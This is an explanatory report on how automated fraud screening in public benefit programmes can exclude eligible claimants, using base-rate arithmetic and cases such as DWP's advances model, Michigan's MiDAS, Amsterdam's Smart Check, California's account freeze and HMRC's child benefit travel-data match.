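# When automated fraud screening keeps eligible people and firms from claiming public support

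## How screening works and how it can defeat a programme

Automated fraud screening is any computer-run check that decides, or helps decide, which claims on public money an agency pays, holds, questions or stops. Governments use such checks for benefits, pensions, health cover, business subsidies and emergency relief. The sums at stake are large. The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) spent £311.2 billion on benefits and State Pension in 2025-26, according to the *Report on Accounts* (2026) by the National Audit Office (NAO), which audits departments for Parliament. This was the 38th year in which the NAO qualified DWP's accounts over fraud and error. In the United States, federal agencies estimated about $186 billion of improper payments for fiscal year 2025, according to *Improper Payments* by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the federal auditor. Improper payments are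 those that break a programme's rules, for whatever reason.

Screening also harms some people who have done nothing wrong. An honest claimant is a person or firm that qualifies for the support and claims it truthfully, even if they make an innocent mistake on the form. Some honest claimants lose their money because a computer wrongly marks their claim as suspect. Others give up over the paperwork, or never apply. If enough of them go without support, screening defeats the programme it is meant to protect, even if the fraud figures improve.

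### One claim from start to finish

A woman in Britain who loses her job can claim Universal Credit, the main benefit for working-age people on low incomes. She first fills in an application with her rent, savings, earnings and household. Software can immediately refuse an incomplete form or compare an answer with a government record. An identity check then establishes whether she is who she claims to be, and an eligibility check establishes whether her circumstances meet the rules and how much she should get. The first payment takes several weeks. If she cannot wait, she can ask for an advance, and a machine-learning model scores that request before she receives any money.

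Screening continues once she is receiving support. Currie and Spring (2025), in *Algorithmic Accountability in the UK*, reconstructed DWP's arrangements from 51 freedom of information requests, only seven of which the department answered in full. They found one team that checks new claims and another, the Risk Review Team, that runs data matches on claims already in payment. Many programmes also have recertification, a periodic check at which recipients must prove their eligibility again. Finally, an agency may reopen a past claim in an audit and ask for money back.

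The timing of a check matters as much as the technique. Checking before payment keeps the money in the programme during the review, but honest applicants receive nothing while they wait. If the check comes after payment, honest recipients have already received money, but a mistaken result can cut off income they have budgeted around or leave them with a debt.

### Four kinds of automated screening

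The oldest kind of screening uses fixed rules to compare a claim with at least one other record of the same person, and it outputs a match or a discrepancy. Currie and Spring report that DWP shares data with other agencies to look for housing, student, mortgage and immigration discrepancies, and that it has agreements with a credit reference agency to find undeclared partners and with banks to find undeclared savings. The US Treasury's Do Not Pay system works the same way when it compares payees with the Social Security Administration's file of deaths. These checks depend on accurate records, so a living person whom a clerk has entered as dead will fail every time.

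Identity and biometric checks compare a document, a face, a fingerprint or a code sent to a phone with what is on file, and return a pass or a fail. Biometric checks usually produce a similarity score, and someone chooses the score needed to pass. The checks do not measure income or need, and they can fail a manual worker with worn fingertips as well as an impostor.

A risk score combines several features of a claim into one number, so that an agency can rank claims and examine those at the top of the list. Counsel's *Good decision making* describes a British example, the Housing Benefit Award Accuracy Initiative, which gives every housing benefit recipient a score meant to gauge whether the award is accurate. Such a score reflects how closely a claimant resembles past problem cases, which is harder for her to explain than a difference between her figure and the bank's.

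Machine-learning models usually produce a risk score too, but an algorithm derives the weights from past cases instead of people setting them. The model that scores Universal Credit advances is a classifier of this kind. It takes live claim data and outputs the probability that a request is fraudulent, according to the government's transparency record, DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model*. DWP trained it on the outcomes of earlier requests, so a fraud that nobody caught at the time presumably went into the training data as an honest claim. High-risk requests go to a member of staff, who sees no score and does not know that the model selected the case. The categories are less distinct in practice, and Currie and Spring found that DWP's own documents used "data matching", "machine learning" and "artificial intelligence" almost interchangeably.

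As of July 2025, the advances model was the only machine-learning model that DWP had running at scale. The department's fairness assessment, *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), covers a year in which DWP paid 1.4 million advances worth £0.8 billion. The model was about three times better at finding fraud risk than a random sample. Requests that it flagged as suspect and staff then approved took a median of one day longer than requests that went through automatically. DWP counted a flag as correct when staff went on to refuse the advance, so the "three times" figure measures agreement with staff decisions, which may not be the same thing as fraud. The figure also doesn't show how many flagged people were honest, since even a good screen can flag mostly honest claimants where fraud is rare.

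A model can flag one group more often than another even when group membership is not among its inputs, because other features of a claim can correlate with it. IMA (2026), a report by the Independent Monitoring Authority, a watchdog for EU citizens' rights in the UK, accepted DWP's assurance that nationality is not a risk factor in the model. Yet the fairness assessment found that the model referred non-UK nationals more often than UK nationals, while staff refused the two groups' referred requests at equivalent rates. If staff decisions are roughly right, a larger share of honest non-UK applicants than of honest UK applicants went through the extra check.

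### Fraud, claimant error and agency error

A wrong payment does not always involve a dishonest person. Each year a specialist DWP team checks a sample of claims, and DWP sorts the overpayments found into three groups, defined in its *Fraud and error in the benefit system* (2026). In fraud, the claimant gave wrong or incomplete information or failed to report a change, could reasonably be expected to know that it mattered, and there is evidence or suspicion of fraudulent intent. In claimant error, the information is wrong in the same ways, but there is no evidence or suspicion of intent. Official error, or agency error, is a mistake or delay by the government. For 2025-26 the NAO reports overpayments of £6.8 billion from fraud, £2.0 billion from claimant error and £1.1 billion from official error, as well as £1.2 billion that officials wrongly underpaid.

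Fraud is by far the largest of these categories and a real reason for screening. But the difference between fraud and claimant error depends on the claimant's state of mind, and "suspicion" is a much lower standard than a conviction. The division between claimant error and official error is also disputed. When a claimant misreports income from another benefit, DWP sometimes records a claimant error even though its own files show that income. The head of the NAO has objected to this since 2018-19 and would classify it as official error.

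American totals are broader still. Of the $186 billion, GAO counts $153.1 billion as overpayments and $10.0 billion as underpayments. For another $14.3 billion, nobody could determine whether the payments were correct, because documents were missing or insufficient. Not all of the total was stolen, so a screen aimed at it will catch many people who have only lost a payslip.

### Who receives the support and who does not

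Take-up is the share of those eligible for a programme who receive it. DWP's *Background information and methodology for financial year ending 2024* (2025) describes two measures of take-up: caseload, which compares the number of recipients with the number who could be receiving support, and expenditure, which compares the money received with what full take-up would cost. An exclusion error occurs when an eligible person or firm goes without support, and an inclusion error when an ineligible one receives it.

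The figures below are invented. They describe a programme with 1,000 eligible households, before and after an agency adds a screen.

| | Before the screen | After the screen |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Eligible and receiving | 800 | 740 |
| Eligible and not receiving (exclusion errors) | 200 | 260 |
| Not eligible but receiving (inclusion errors) | 50 | 20 |
| Take-up | 80% | 74% |
| Share of recipients with no right to the support | 5.9% | 2.6% |

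An agency that published only the bottom row would report that it had more than halved the problem, but it would also have lost two honest households for every false claim it stopped. The screen did not cause 200 of the 260 exclusion errors, because those households were already going without support. An exclusion error also does not always mean that somebody made a bad decision. The World Bank's *Revisiting Targeting in Social Assistance* describes a family that falls into poverty a few days before a survey and has not yet applied. The survey will record the family as poor and uncovered, although no official has turned it away.

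A programme can have high rates of both errors. Pension Credit, which tops up the incomes of poorer pensioners in Britain, had the highest overpayment rate of any DWP benefit in 2025-26, at 10% of spending. Its take-up was 62% in 2023-24, according to Credit Connect's *Up to £2.5bn Pension Credit goes unclaimed by 950,000 eligible families* (2025). Universal Credit, the benefit with the machine-learning screen, has no official take-up rate, which DWP was still developing in October 2025, to compare with its fraud rate.

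Stopping inclusion errors can help the people whom a programme leaves out if its budget is fixed and too small for everyone eligible. *Revisiting Targeting in Social Assistance* argues that, under such a budget, each payment to someone outside the target group uses up money that could have reached a poor household. The argument does not apply where the law promises payment to everyone who qualifies, because stopping a false claim then saves the treasury money but does nothing directly for an eligible person who has dropped out.

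### Why eligible people go without

Many eligible people do not claim public support even when nobody suspects them of fraud. In the United States, food assistance reaches 82% of those eligible, and Temporary Assistance for Needy Families, the main cash welfare programme, reaches 28%, according to rates reproduced in Healthcare Economist's *Why don’t more people take up public services*. The standard explanation is administrative burden. *Administrative Burdens in the Social Safety Net* (Herd and Moynihan, 2025) divides this burden into three kinds of cost.

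Learning costs are the time and effort of finding out that a programme exists, whether one qualifies, and how to enrol. Compliance costs are the work of proving eligibility, including forms, documents, fees, travel, and responding to further requests from officials. Psychological costs include the stigma of claiming, the loss of autonomy under supervision, the stress of not knowing the outcome, and fear of the state's coercive power. Herd and Moynihan add that those with the fewest resources and the greatest needs may struggle most with these burdens. The burdens can therefore screen out the people a programme is most meant to reach.

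Paperwork requirements alone can cause many people to lose public support. In Tennessee, almost 250,000 children lost public health cover between 2016 and 2019, according to Herd and Moynihan, quoted in Conversable Economist (2025). Of those who lost coverage, 67% did so because a form was not returned. The renewal packet was 47 pages long, and many families probably never received it because the state had an old address. These are procedural denials, in which the agency ends support over a missing document or a missed step without finding the person ineligible. Some of those children may no longer have qualified, but an unreturned form does not show which ones.

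Automated screening can raise or lower these burdens. A data match that confirms someone's earnings spares them from sending payslips. Before the advances model and other data-driven controls, DWP made every Universal Credit claimant attend a face-to-face appointment before it paid an advance, a heavy compliance burden on everybody to catch a few. The effect of screening depends largely on what the system does when records disagree and who then has to resolve the discrepancy.

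### When a screen undermines its policy

A screen undermines its policy when, judged by the programme's purpose, the support lost by honest claimants outweighs the false claims it prevents. The purpose matters because losing the same sum can do more harm in one programme than in another. Food assistance exists so that people can eat, so a month's wrongful delay is a failure even if the arrears arrive later. A relief grant that reaches a firm after it has closed has failed completely, even if the accounts record it as paid. How to weigh the two errors is partly a political choice, but the programme's stated aim narrows it. The screen also has to be compared with what the agency would otherwise do, which is sometimes no check at all and sometimes the compulsory appointment.

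Screening can exclude honest claimants in several ways. It may wrongly flag an eligible person, so that her payments stop or never start. It may require proof that she cannot provide in time, for example because her employer has closed down or the scanner cannot read her thumbprint. Banks, shops, childcare providers and other intermediaries may respond to the scrutiny by dropping customers who could cause them trouble. Some people are too afraid to claim at all, often after seeing what happened to someone else.

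Only some of the figures needed to weigh the advances model's benefits against its harms are available. DWP's most senior official, Schofield (2025), in *DWP Public Accounts Committee Hearing*, told Parliament that the model had directly saved less than £5 million over three years, through about 7,000 requests that staff refused after it flagged them. He argued that the department's controls as a whole had indirectly prevented far more. He may well be right, since estimated losses on advances have fallen from £100-150 million over 18 months to between nothing and £60 million a year, although the definitions changed. He also acknowledged that DWP has no formal programme of random checks to measure what share of advance requests is fraudulent. The one-day median delay looks small, but there is no published count of honest people whom staff refused or who gave up. Deterrence is also hard to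 measure, because people who are put off applying leave no record, whether they are honest or not.

Much of the causal evidence on how screening affects honest claimants predates machine learning. One of the most informative cases is Indiana, which in 2006 gave IBM a ten-year contract to automate the work of its welfare caseworkers. *Certification and Recertification in Welfare Programs* found that food-assistance enrolment was down 15% a year after the change. That system processed applications remotely and did not predict fraud. The published evidence on the advances model does concern machine learning, but it measures how well the model finds suspect requests and how long payment takes, and includes little on who drops out. Findings from the older systems should apply best to what happens after a claim is flagged, because a demand for documents is much the same burden whether a fixed rule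 or a classifier triggered it. They are a poor guide to whom a machine-learning model will flag.

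## Why an accurate screen can flag mostly honest claimants

The share of flagged claimants who are honest depends heavily on how rare false claims are. The arithmetic is the same for a fixed rule, a fingerprint reader, a risk score or a machine-learning model, because each ends up dividing claims into flagged and not flagged.

### A million claims

Suppose an agency receives 1,000,000 claims and 2% of them are false (the numbers are invented). That makes 20,000 false claims and 980,000 honest ones. The agency's screen catches 80% of the false claims, which is 16,000. It also has a false positive rate of 5%, meaning it flags 5% of honest claims, which is 49,000. Staff now have 65,000 flagged claims to deal with. Precision, the share of flagged claims that are false, is 16,000 divided by 65,000, or about 25%, so about three in four flagged claimants are honest.

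The screen is about twelve times better than chance, since a random sample of 65,000 claims would contain only 1,300 false ones. It is also right on 94.7% of all claims, but that figure is nearly worthless as a measure of quality, because an agency that flagged nobody would be right on 98%. The screen still flags mostly honest claimants because the 5% applies to honest claims, which are 49 times as numerous as the false claims to which the 80% applies.

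In general, if *p* is the share of claims that are false (the base rate), *s* the share of false claims that the screen catches, and *f* the false positive rate, then

precision = *ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

Keeping the same screen and changing only the base rate gives very different results:

| Share of claims that are false | False claims flagged | Honest claims flagged | Precision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
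| 0.5% | 4,000 | 49,750 | 7% |
| 2% | 16,000 | 49,000 | 25% |
| 5% | 40,000 | 47,500 | 46% |
| 10% | 80,000 | 45,000 | 64% |
| 50% | 400,000 | 25,000 | 94% |

With these error rates, false claims have to reach nearly 6% of the total before half the flags are correct. Precision, the share of flags that are correct, can also be calculated by multiplying the base rate by how many times better than random the screen is. A model that is three times better than random, like DWP's advances model, has a precision of 6% if 2% of claims are false, and 30% if 10% are. DWP has no measured base rate for advance requests, so it cannot calculate its model's precision this way.

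An agency has little control over the base rate, but it chooses the threshold, the score above which the screen flags a claim. The next table uses a base rate of 2% again and varies the threshold.

| Threshold | False claims caught | Honest claims flagged | Precision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Strict | 10,000 (50%) | 9,800 (1%) | 51% |
| Middle | 16,000 (80%) | 49,000 (5%) | 25% |
| Loose | 18,000 (90%) | 196,000 (20%) | 8% |

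Moving from the strict threshold to the middle one adds between six and seven wrongful flags for each extra false claim caught, while moving from the middle to the loose one adds more than 70. The average precision at a given threshold doesn't show this difference because it covers all the claims flagged at that threshold. An agency deciding whether to loosen its screen should look at the claims that would be newly flagged.

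### Whether an honest person should claim

An honest person who knows that the screen makes mistakes has to decide whether the support is worth the risk. In the simplest version, she claims only if

*B* − *c* − *qL* > 0,

where *B* is the benefit, *c* the cost to her of the paperwork, *q* the chance of a wrongful flag and *L* the loss that such a flag brings, including delay, time spent on an appeal and any penalty. Say the paperwork costs her 150, the chance of a wrongful flag is 5% and the loss is 4,000. The expected loss from a flag is then 200. A benefit of 1,000 leaves her 650 better off and is still worth claiming. A benefit of 300 leaves her 50 worse off, so she should stay away, although she is fully entitled to it.

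People with small entitlements therefore drop out first. For the benefit of 300, the break-even chance of a wrongful flag is 3.75%, while someone entitled to 1,000 would accept a chance of up to about 21%. A data match is more likely to go wrong for a worker with irregular shifts and three employers than for someone on a fixed salary, and the loss is greater for a household with no savings. Many people on low incomes would also pay much more than 200 to avoid a 5% chance of losing 4,000, although the formula treats that risk as equal to a certain loss of 200.

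Officials who set the threshold may misjudge how claimants see it. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* (2025) summarises surveys that gave more than 3,200 people in the US and the UK a hypothetical choice between a slower decision by a human and a faster one by AI with a 5% to 30% higher risk of wrongful rejection. Benefit recipients were less willing than others to choose AI, and people who did not receive benefits overestimated how far recipients would trust it, even when the researchers paid them for accurate guesses. Many British participants also preferred human caseworkers when speed and accuracy were equal, so part of the reluctance is about AI itself and would not apply to a simple data match.

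If honest people do stay away, the screen's precision can rise. In the million-claim example, if a tenth of the honest claimants gave up, wrongful flags would fall from 49,000 to 44,100 and precision would rise from about 25% to 27%. An agency that looked only at its flagged cases would see an improvement.

### Why wrongful flags weaken deterrence

Wrongful flags can make fraud more attractive, a standard result in the economics of law enforcement. A penalty deters lying only to the extent that liars expect to lose more than honest people do, and wrongful flags reduce that difference by penalizing honest people. This weakens the case for tolerating wrongful flags in order to deter fraud.

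Suppose a claimant is entitled to some support and could get more by hiding part of her earnings. At the middle threshold, she has an 80% chance of being flagged if she lies and a 5% chance if she tells the truth. If a flag costs her 4,000 either way, lying raises her expected loss by 3,000, from 200 to 3,200. If the agency moves to the loose threshold, the screen flags 90% of liars but also 20% of honest claimants. Lying then raises her expected loss by only 2,800, from 800 to 3,600, so the deterrent is weaker even though the screen catches more fraud.

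This argument is weaker when staff quickly clear honest people after a flag, because honest people then lose much less from a flag than dishonest people do, and most of the deterrent remains. The argument also applies only to people who have an honest claim to make. An identity thief's alternative to a false claim is to make no claim, which carries no risk of a wrongful flag, so mistakes about honest claimants do not make his crime more tempting.

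Models of enforcement often leave out such mistakes. *Combatting Misreporting Fraud in Government Benefits Programs* (Jalota, Tsao and Pavone, 2026) analyses a game in which an administrator can pay to audit a claim, always learns the truth from the audit, and fines only people who misreported. In the main version, the threat of an audit keeps misreporting low enough that the administrator never needs to carry one out. With only two types of claimant, the audit budget and the remaining excess payments together never cost more than having no auditor, and with more types this holds under a mild condition on the fine. This is a strong theoretical case for enforcement, and the paper supports it with a numerical study of transit benefits for federal employees in Washington, D.C. But an honest claimant in this game never pays a fine, so *qL* is zero. The result is therefore a best case and does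 not carry over to a screen that sometimes penalises people who told the truth.

### Michigan's MiDAS

Between October 2013 and August 2015, Michigan's unemployment agency penalised many people who had not committed fraud. Its Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) used fixed rules, not machine learning. *Opinion and Order Denying Motion to Certify Class*, a ruling by the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan in a lawsuit by five former claimants, describes the rules in detail.

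MiDAS compared each claimant's benefit record with the wages that employers reported for each quarter. The agency asked employers to break those wages down by week. When an employer did not, MiDAS spread the total evenly over the quarter's 13 weeks. Suppose a woman earns $6,500 in the first five weeks of a quarter, loses her job and truthfully claims benefits for the other eight. MiDAS would show her earning $500 in every week, including the eight she spent out of work. Anyone who loses a job mid-quarter fits this pattern, so the rule treated an ordinary feature of unemployment as a sign of fraud.

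MiDAS then sent the claimant a questionnaire asking whether she had intentionally given false information and why she had believed she was entitled to benefits. The second question came with a list of possible answers. If she chose "I needed the money", or answered that someone else had filed or certified the claim for her, the software found fraud even if she had denied any intent. If she did not reply within 10 days online or 14 days by post, it found fraud by default. The system reviewed claims up to six years old, so some questionnaires went to people who had stopped receiving benefits long before. People who had chosen paperless contact received an email that told them to check their account but did not mention fraud. When letters came back undelivered, the agency kept using the same addresses.

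After a default finding, a claimant received two notices with the same title and form number but often different case numbers, and neither mentioned the other. One explained why the agency thought it had overpaid, while the other stated that the claimant had intentionally misled the agency, without saying why it had concluded this. The claimant then received a bill for the overpayment, plus interest of 1% a month and a penalty of twice the overpayment if it was under $500 or four times if it was larger. A claimant who did not appeal within 30 days could lose her tax refunds and part of her wages.

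The lead plaintiff, Patti Jo Cahoo, received a bill for $7,095 in benefits and $28,380 in penalties after she failed to answer a questionnaire. According to the record, someone checked her online account 22 times between the questionnaire and the finding, so her case is not a clean example of missing notice, but it does show the size of the loss. With a fourfold penalty, a wrongful finding that nobody corrects costs the claimant five times her benefit (*L* = 5*B*). If the chance of such a finding were 20%, the expected loss would equal the whole benefit, and no benefit would be worth claiming, however large.

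### What the 93% figure covers

The 93% error rate for which MiDAS is best known covers only "auto-adjudicated" cases, meaning those the computer decided. The state had reviewed 22,427 of these, overturning 20,965 and upholding 1,462, while cases with some staff involvement were still under review (Associated Press, 2017). Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported the 93% along with a total of 53,633 fraud cases, but the rate does not apply to that total. Kohl's law review case study, *Automated Stategraft*, mistakenly applies it to more than 60,000 determinations.

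The complete results came in August 2017, in Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017). They cover 62,784 cases in which the claimant had not appealed:

| How the agency originally decided the case | Cases | Share reversed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| By computer | 40,195 | 85% |
| Flagged by computer, then referred to an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |
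| All | 62,784 | about 70% |

The boundary between these groups is uncertain. The agency told the court that only about 14.8% of its determinations might have been "auto-adjudicated" in the sense used in an earlier lawsuit. The common figure of 40,000 people falsely accused matches a count in Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), but that was the number of people whose cases were under review, including those whose fraud findings the agency later confirmed.

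A reversal also does not prove that the person was entitled to the money. According to the agency's final announcement, most of the people whose findings it reversed had received benefits they were not entitled to, but had not intended fraud. The examiners overturned every finding that rested only on an unanswered questionnaire, regardless of the facts. In a progress report on the cases with staff involvement, 72% of the reversals were due to averaged wages, a method that the US Department of Labor had since disallowed. The agency reversed those findings unless the employer supplied weekly figures, which employers often did not do. Some real fraud probably went unpunished this way. So the 93% is the share of the computer's fraud accusations that did not hold up, which does not mean that 93% of the accused were honest claimants who had been paid correctly.

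Even so, this is a terrible record for a system that imposed fourfold penalties. The lower reversal rate for cases with an investigator suggests that human review helped, though the agency may have referred a different kind of case to investigators. The lesson about default findings applies directly to a modern machine-learning screen, because a better model at the first step would not have helped a person who never saw the questionnaire. The 93% figure does not apply, because it reflects Michigan's wage rule and how the state treated claimants who did not respond.

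### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam tried to avoid this kind of disaster with Smart Check, a machine-learning model that scored welfare applications. The city wanted it to send fewer people to investigators while finding a larger share of applications with real problems. A flag did not stop a payment by itself. According to the Dutch Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness*, one enforcement employee checked whether the case deserved investigation, a second investigated it, and someone in another department made the decision. But an investigation could mean handing over bank statements or receiving a home visit. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) reports that more than half of the city's existing investigations of applications found no wrongdoing.

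The model was an "explainable boosting machine", a type of algorithm that lets people see how each input affects the score. It used 15 inputs, such as assets and earlier benefit claims, and left out gender, nationality and age. The city trained it on about 3,400 past investigations and flagged any application that scored above 0.56. The model learned to predict the label "investigation-worthy", which is broader than fraud and which the city admitted was open to subjective interpretation.

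The first version of Amsterdam's model was biased in tests that had no consequences for applicants. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* describes tests that the city ran on its data for journalists. The model was 30% more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch citizenship than people with it, and almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. Whether the model was biased against non-Dutch applicants depends on how fairness is defined. Among applicants who did not merit investigation, it flagged 44% of non-Dutch people and 26% of Dutch people. Among the people it flagged, it was wrong about 33% of the non-Dutch and 40% of the Dutch. Both results are possible because a larger share of non-Dutch applications were labelled investigation-worthy in the data. When that share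 differs between groups, reducing one gap tends to widen the other.

Amsterdam chose to equalise the share of each group that the model wrongly flagged, and reweighted the training data to do so. Cases that merited investigation counted for less if the applicant had a non-Western nationality and for more if the nationality was Western, with the opposite weights for other cases. In tests the gap between nationalities almost disappeared, but the gap between full-time parents and other applicants grew. In the city's internal tests, the model was also 20% more accurate than caseworkers.

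These gains disappeared in the live pilot in 2023, when the model screened nearly 1,600 applications. Smart Check flagged more people than the caseworkers' process had, although it was meant to flag fewer, and it was no better at identifying applications that deserved investigation. The bias also returned in the opposite direction, with women now 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch nationals more likely than non-Dutch nationals. Accounts of the pilot differ on whether caseworkers screened the same applications in parallel, so the comparison with their process is less certain than the figures on bias.

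Lighthouse Reports suspects that the threshold was too low, and the base rates support this. More than half of the training cases merited investigation, while caseworkers had flagged only about 7% of the city's benefit recipients. According to the published error rates for Dutch applicants, the first version flagged about 44% of the applications that merited investigation and 26% of the others. Nearly half the applications in that data merited investigation, so 60% of the flagged applications did. With the same error rates and a base rate of 7%, only about 11% would. A higher threshold would have reduced the number of wrongful flags, but it might not have fixed the bias, and nobody has fully explained why the bias reversed.

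In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official responsible for social affairs, stopped the pilot. He later said he would have found it very hard to justify an algorithm with "enormous bias". The project's manager had wanted about 12 more months of testing, but accepted that the city could not be sure the model didn't discriminate. The project had cost roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consultancy Deloitte. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, objected that the city went back to caseworkers whose decisions were biased against women and Dutch nationals. Ending the pilot did leave those biases in place, but the model had also failed at its main purpose, so it offered little benefit to outweigh its mistakes.

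### How cheap checks multiply wrongful flags

A screen can become more accurate and still harm more honest people, because automation lets an agency check more claims. Imagine that the agency with a million claims used to check a random 50,000 by hand. Its staff caught 70% of the false claims they checked and wrongly flagged 10% of the honest ones. They made 700 correct flags and 4,900 wrongful ones, a precision of 12.5%. The agency then buys the automated screen and runs it on every claim. The false positive rate halves to 5% and precision doubles to about 25%, but wrongful flags rise tenfold, from 4,900 to 49,000. To keep them at 4,900, the new screen would need a false positive rate of 0.5%.

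The agency also catches 16,000 false claims instead of 700, which may well justify the change if a wrongful flag does an honest person very little harm. Repeating the check makes this tradeoff worse. A monthly check with a 1% false positive rate will flag about 11% of honest recipients at least once in a year if its mistakes are independent. Often they are not, and the same bad records cause the same people to be flagged repeatedly.

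MiDAS followed this pattern. It could search six years of old claims at almost no extra cost, and Kohl reports that it decided more fraud cases in two years than the agency had processed in either of the previous two decades. Amsterdam's caseworkers already looked at every application, so Smart Check's extra flags came from how the model sorted applications, not from wider coverage. The city's investigators also had to handle each flag, which limited how many flags the screen could usefully produce. Michigan had removed that limit by also automating the questionnaire, the finding, the bill and the collection.

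## What happens to a claim after it is flagged

The harm from a wrongful flag depends on what the agency does next, so two screens with the same error rates can do very different amounts of harm. A flag from DWP's advances model delayed the typical approved applicant by a day, while one from MiDAS could lead to a bill for five times the benefit. The table lists the usual next steps, roughly from mildest to harshest, with example deadlines from Michigan and from the cases in this section.

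| Consequence | Who must act | By when | What silence leads to |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reminder message | The claimant, if her answer was wrong | On the spot | The claim goes ahead as filed |
| Request for documents | The claimant | One month (UK child benefit since March 2026) | Payments stop |
| Payment while the check runs | Agency staff | Whenever staff finish | Payments continue, though a debt may build up |
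| Held payment | The claimant, agency staff or both | 30 days (US identity letters) | The agency keeps the money |
| Stopped payment | The claimant | One month (UK child benefit in 2025) | The agency ends the award |
| Demand for repayment | The claimant, who must pay or appeal | 30 days (Michigan) | The agency can take tax refunds and part of her wages |

Agencies often combine these steps. If they stop payment before asking for bank statements, a routine request becomes an emergency for the claimant. A missing reply is also hard to interpret. Impostors usually don't answer a demand for proof of identity, but neither do people who have moved house or think the letter is a scam. An agency that treats silence as an admission cuts off all of these people and may record them all as prevented fraud.

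### California's mass freeze

In 2020 California's Employment Development Department (EDD), which pays unemployment benefits, faced a surge in both claims and organised theft. The Legislative Analyst's Office (2021), which advises the state legislature, reported that new claims regularly exceeded 400,000 a week in the spring and summer. From October they ran at about 200,000 a week, still around five times the normal level. EDD blamed domestic and international crime rings, which mainly targeted a federal pandemic programme covering the self-employed. EDD also estimated that it had paid $810 million on claims in prisoners' names. The California State Auditor (2021) attributed these payments to EDD's failure to compare claims regularly with inmate records.

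EDD brought in the identity-checking company ID.me in October 2020. In December it hired Thomson Reuters to review its data against "industry-standards fraud measures", according to its reply to the California State Auditor. That description does not specify whether the review used fixed rules, a risk score or machine learning.

EDD then applied the results to claims already on its books and found about 3.5 million "potentially fraudulent" ones, according to CBS News' *1.4 Million Virus Unemployment Claims Suspended In California*. It had already disqualified nearly 2 million of these, and it suspended payment on about 1.4 million more until the claimants proved who they were. Many people lost access to their accounts on New Year's Eve. A month later hundreds of thousands were still without money, and the rush to verify was causing delays, according to ABC10's *State analyst questions EDD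 decision to suspend 1.4 million accounts*. The legislature's analyst criticised EDD for suspending so many accounts without warning.

By 18 February 2021 EDD had told 1.1 million of these people to verify their identities. About 409,000 had succeeded, 71,000 had given up or failed, and EDD knew or suspected fraud in 67,000 claims, according to Pacific Coast Business Times' *State says it's still getting a handle on unemployment fraud*. Another 454,000 had never opened the email. They may include thieves who never checked the address they signed up with and honest people who never checked their spam folders, so the six-to-one ratio of verified claimants to known or suspected frauds is nearly useless. In 2022 the legislature's analyst estimated that about 600,000 of the 1.1 million claims were legitimate.

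So EDD interrupted the income of some 600,000 honest claimants to stop at most 500,000 other claims. It faced a real emergency, and money that reaches a crime ring is very hard to get back. But it could have asked for verification first and suspended only those who missed a deadline, or started with the most suspicious claims. It would have had trouble identifying those, because it did not measure how well any of its fraud tools worked, according to the California State Auditor. EDD had also had a warning in September 2020, when it told Bank of America to freeze 344,000 benefit debit cards without a plan for unfreezing those that belonged to legitimate claimants.

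### Child benefit and the missing return journeys

The UK's tax authority, HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), made a similar mistake in 2025, though not during an emergency. HMRC pays Child Benefit to about 6.9 million families, and it may hear nothing from a family between a child's birth and sixteenth birthday. Some parents move abroad and keep collecting the benefit. To find them, HMRC sent claimants' details to the Home Office, which compared them with airline passenger data and returned the names of people who seemed to have been away for at least 12 weeks. The National Audit Office's *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026) describes what followed. The system matched data and did not use a predictive model, and HMRC staff made each decision to suspend a payment.

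HMRC's 2024 pilot went fairly well. Before contacting anyone, experienced staff checked payroll tax records for signs that the claimant still had a job in Britain, and they dropped 527 of the 4,183 cases they investigated. HMRC stopped payments to the other 3,656 claimants and asked them for proof of residence. It eventually found 61% of them ineligible and took this as support for stopping payments immediately. But 1,411 eligible families had also lost their payments, at least for a while.

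HMRC then expanded the exercise and made it worse in three ways. Experienced staff were not available in time, so HMRC used temporary workers. It judged the payroll check too complicated for them and moved it to the end of the process. It also replaced a six-page letter with a 14-page one, which had more than 70 questions for anyone who had travelled to the European Economic Area. HMRC believes most of the people affected had done so. Finally, the Home Office match began to cover five years of travel instead of one, which nobody had planned and HMRC noticed only after the rollout had begun.

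Between August and October 2025, HMRC stopped payments to 23,794 claimants. They had a month to send four kinds of evidence, including travel tickets, bank statements and letters from a school and a doctor. HMRC ended the awards of those who did not reply.

The match had a basic fault because its data recorded plans to fly, so a family that cancelled a holiday could appear to have left the country for good. It also used only flights, so it missed anyone who came home by ferry, by the Channel Tunnel or across the land border from Ireland. The Detail's *HMRC 'urgently reviewing' flawed benefit crackdown as families impacted across the UK* describes a father who flew from London to France with his wife and daughter for Easter and returned by ferry, when officials scanned their passports. Some cases concerned children born after the supposed absence.

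HMRC was wrong when it initially said, in a statement reproduced by Revenuebenefits, that it was "confident that the majority have been suspended correctly". About 14,400 of the 23,700 closed cases (61%) concerned people who were still eligible, according to nearly final figures that HMRC's chief executive gave Parliament's Treasury Committee in a September 2026 letter (Marks, 2026). The other 9,300 concerned people who were not eligible. In Northern Ireland, 744 of 826 claimants (90%) were eligible.

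HMRC brought back a simplified version of the payroll check in late October, and it had cleared 5,327 claimants by mid-November. More than a third of the eligible families had therefore lost their payments over a question HMRC could have answered from its own records. HMRC could not tell the National Audit Office how long reinstatement took on average, but it had completed 76% of the eligible cases by mid-November and 93% by the end of December. It apologised and backdated the payments, and by April 2026 it had paid £3,200 in compensation to 51 people.

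Neither side of the 61–39 split is entirely reliable. Once the problems emerged, HMRC let people confirm their eligibility by telephone without documents, so some of the 14,400 people confirmed as eligible may have moved abroad. The ineligible total includes people whose awards HMRC ended because they did not reply, and the published figures do not separate them from those for whom it found evidence of emigration. The timing suggests that many did not reply. HMRC had classed only 1,000 claimants as ineligible by the end of December, but 9,600 by the end of February, after the extended deadlines had passed. The total then fell to 9,300 as some people successfully challenged the decision.

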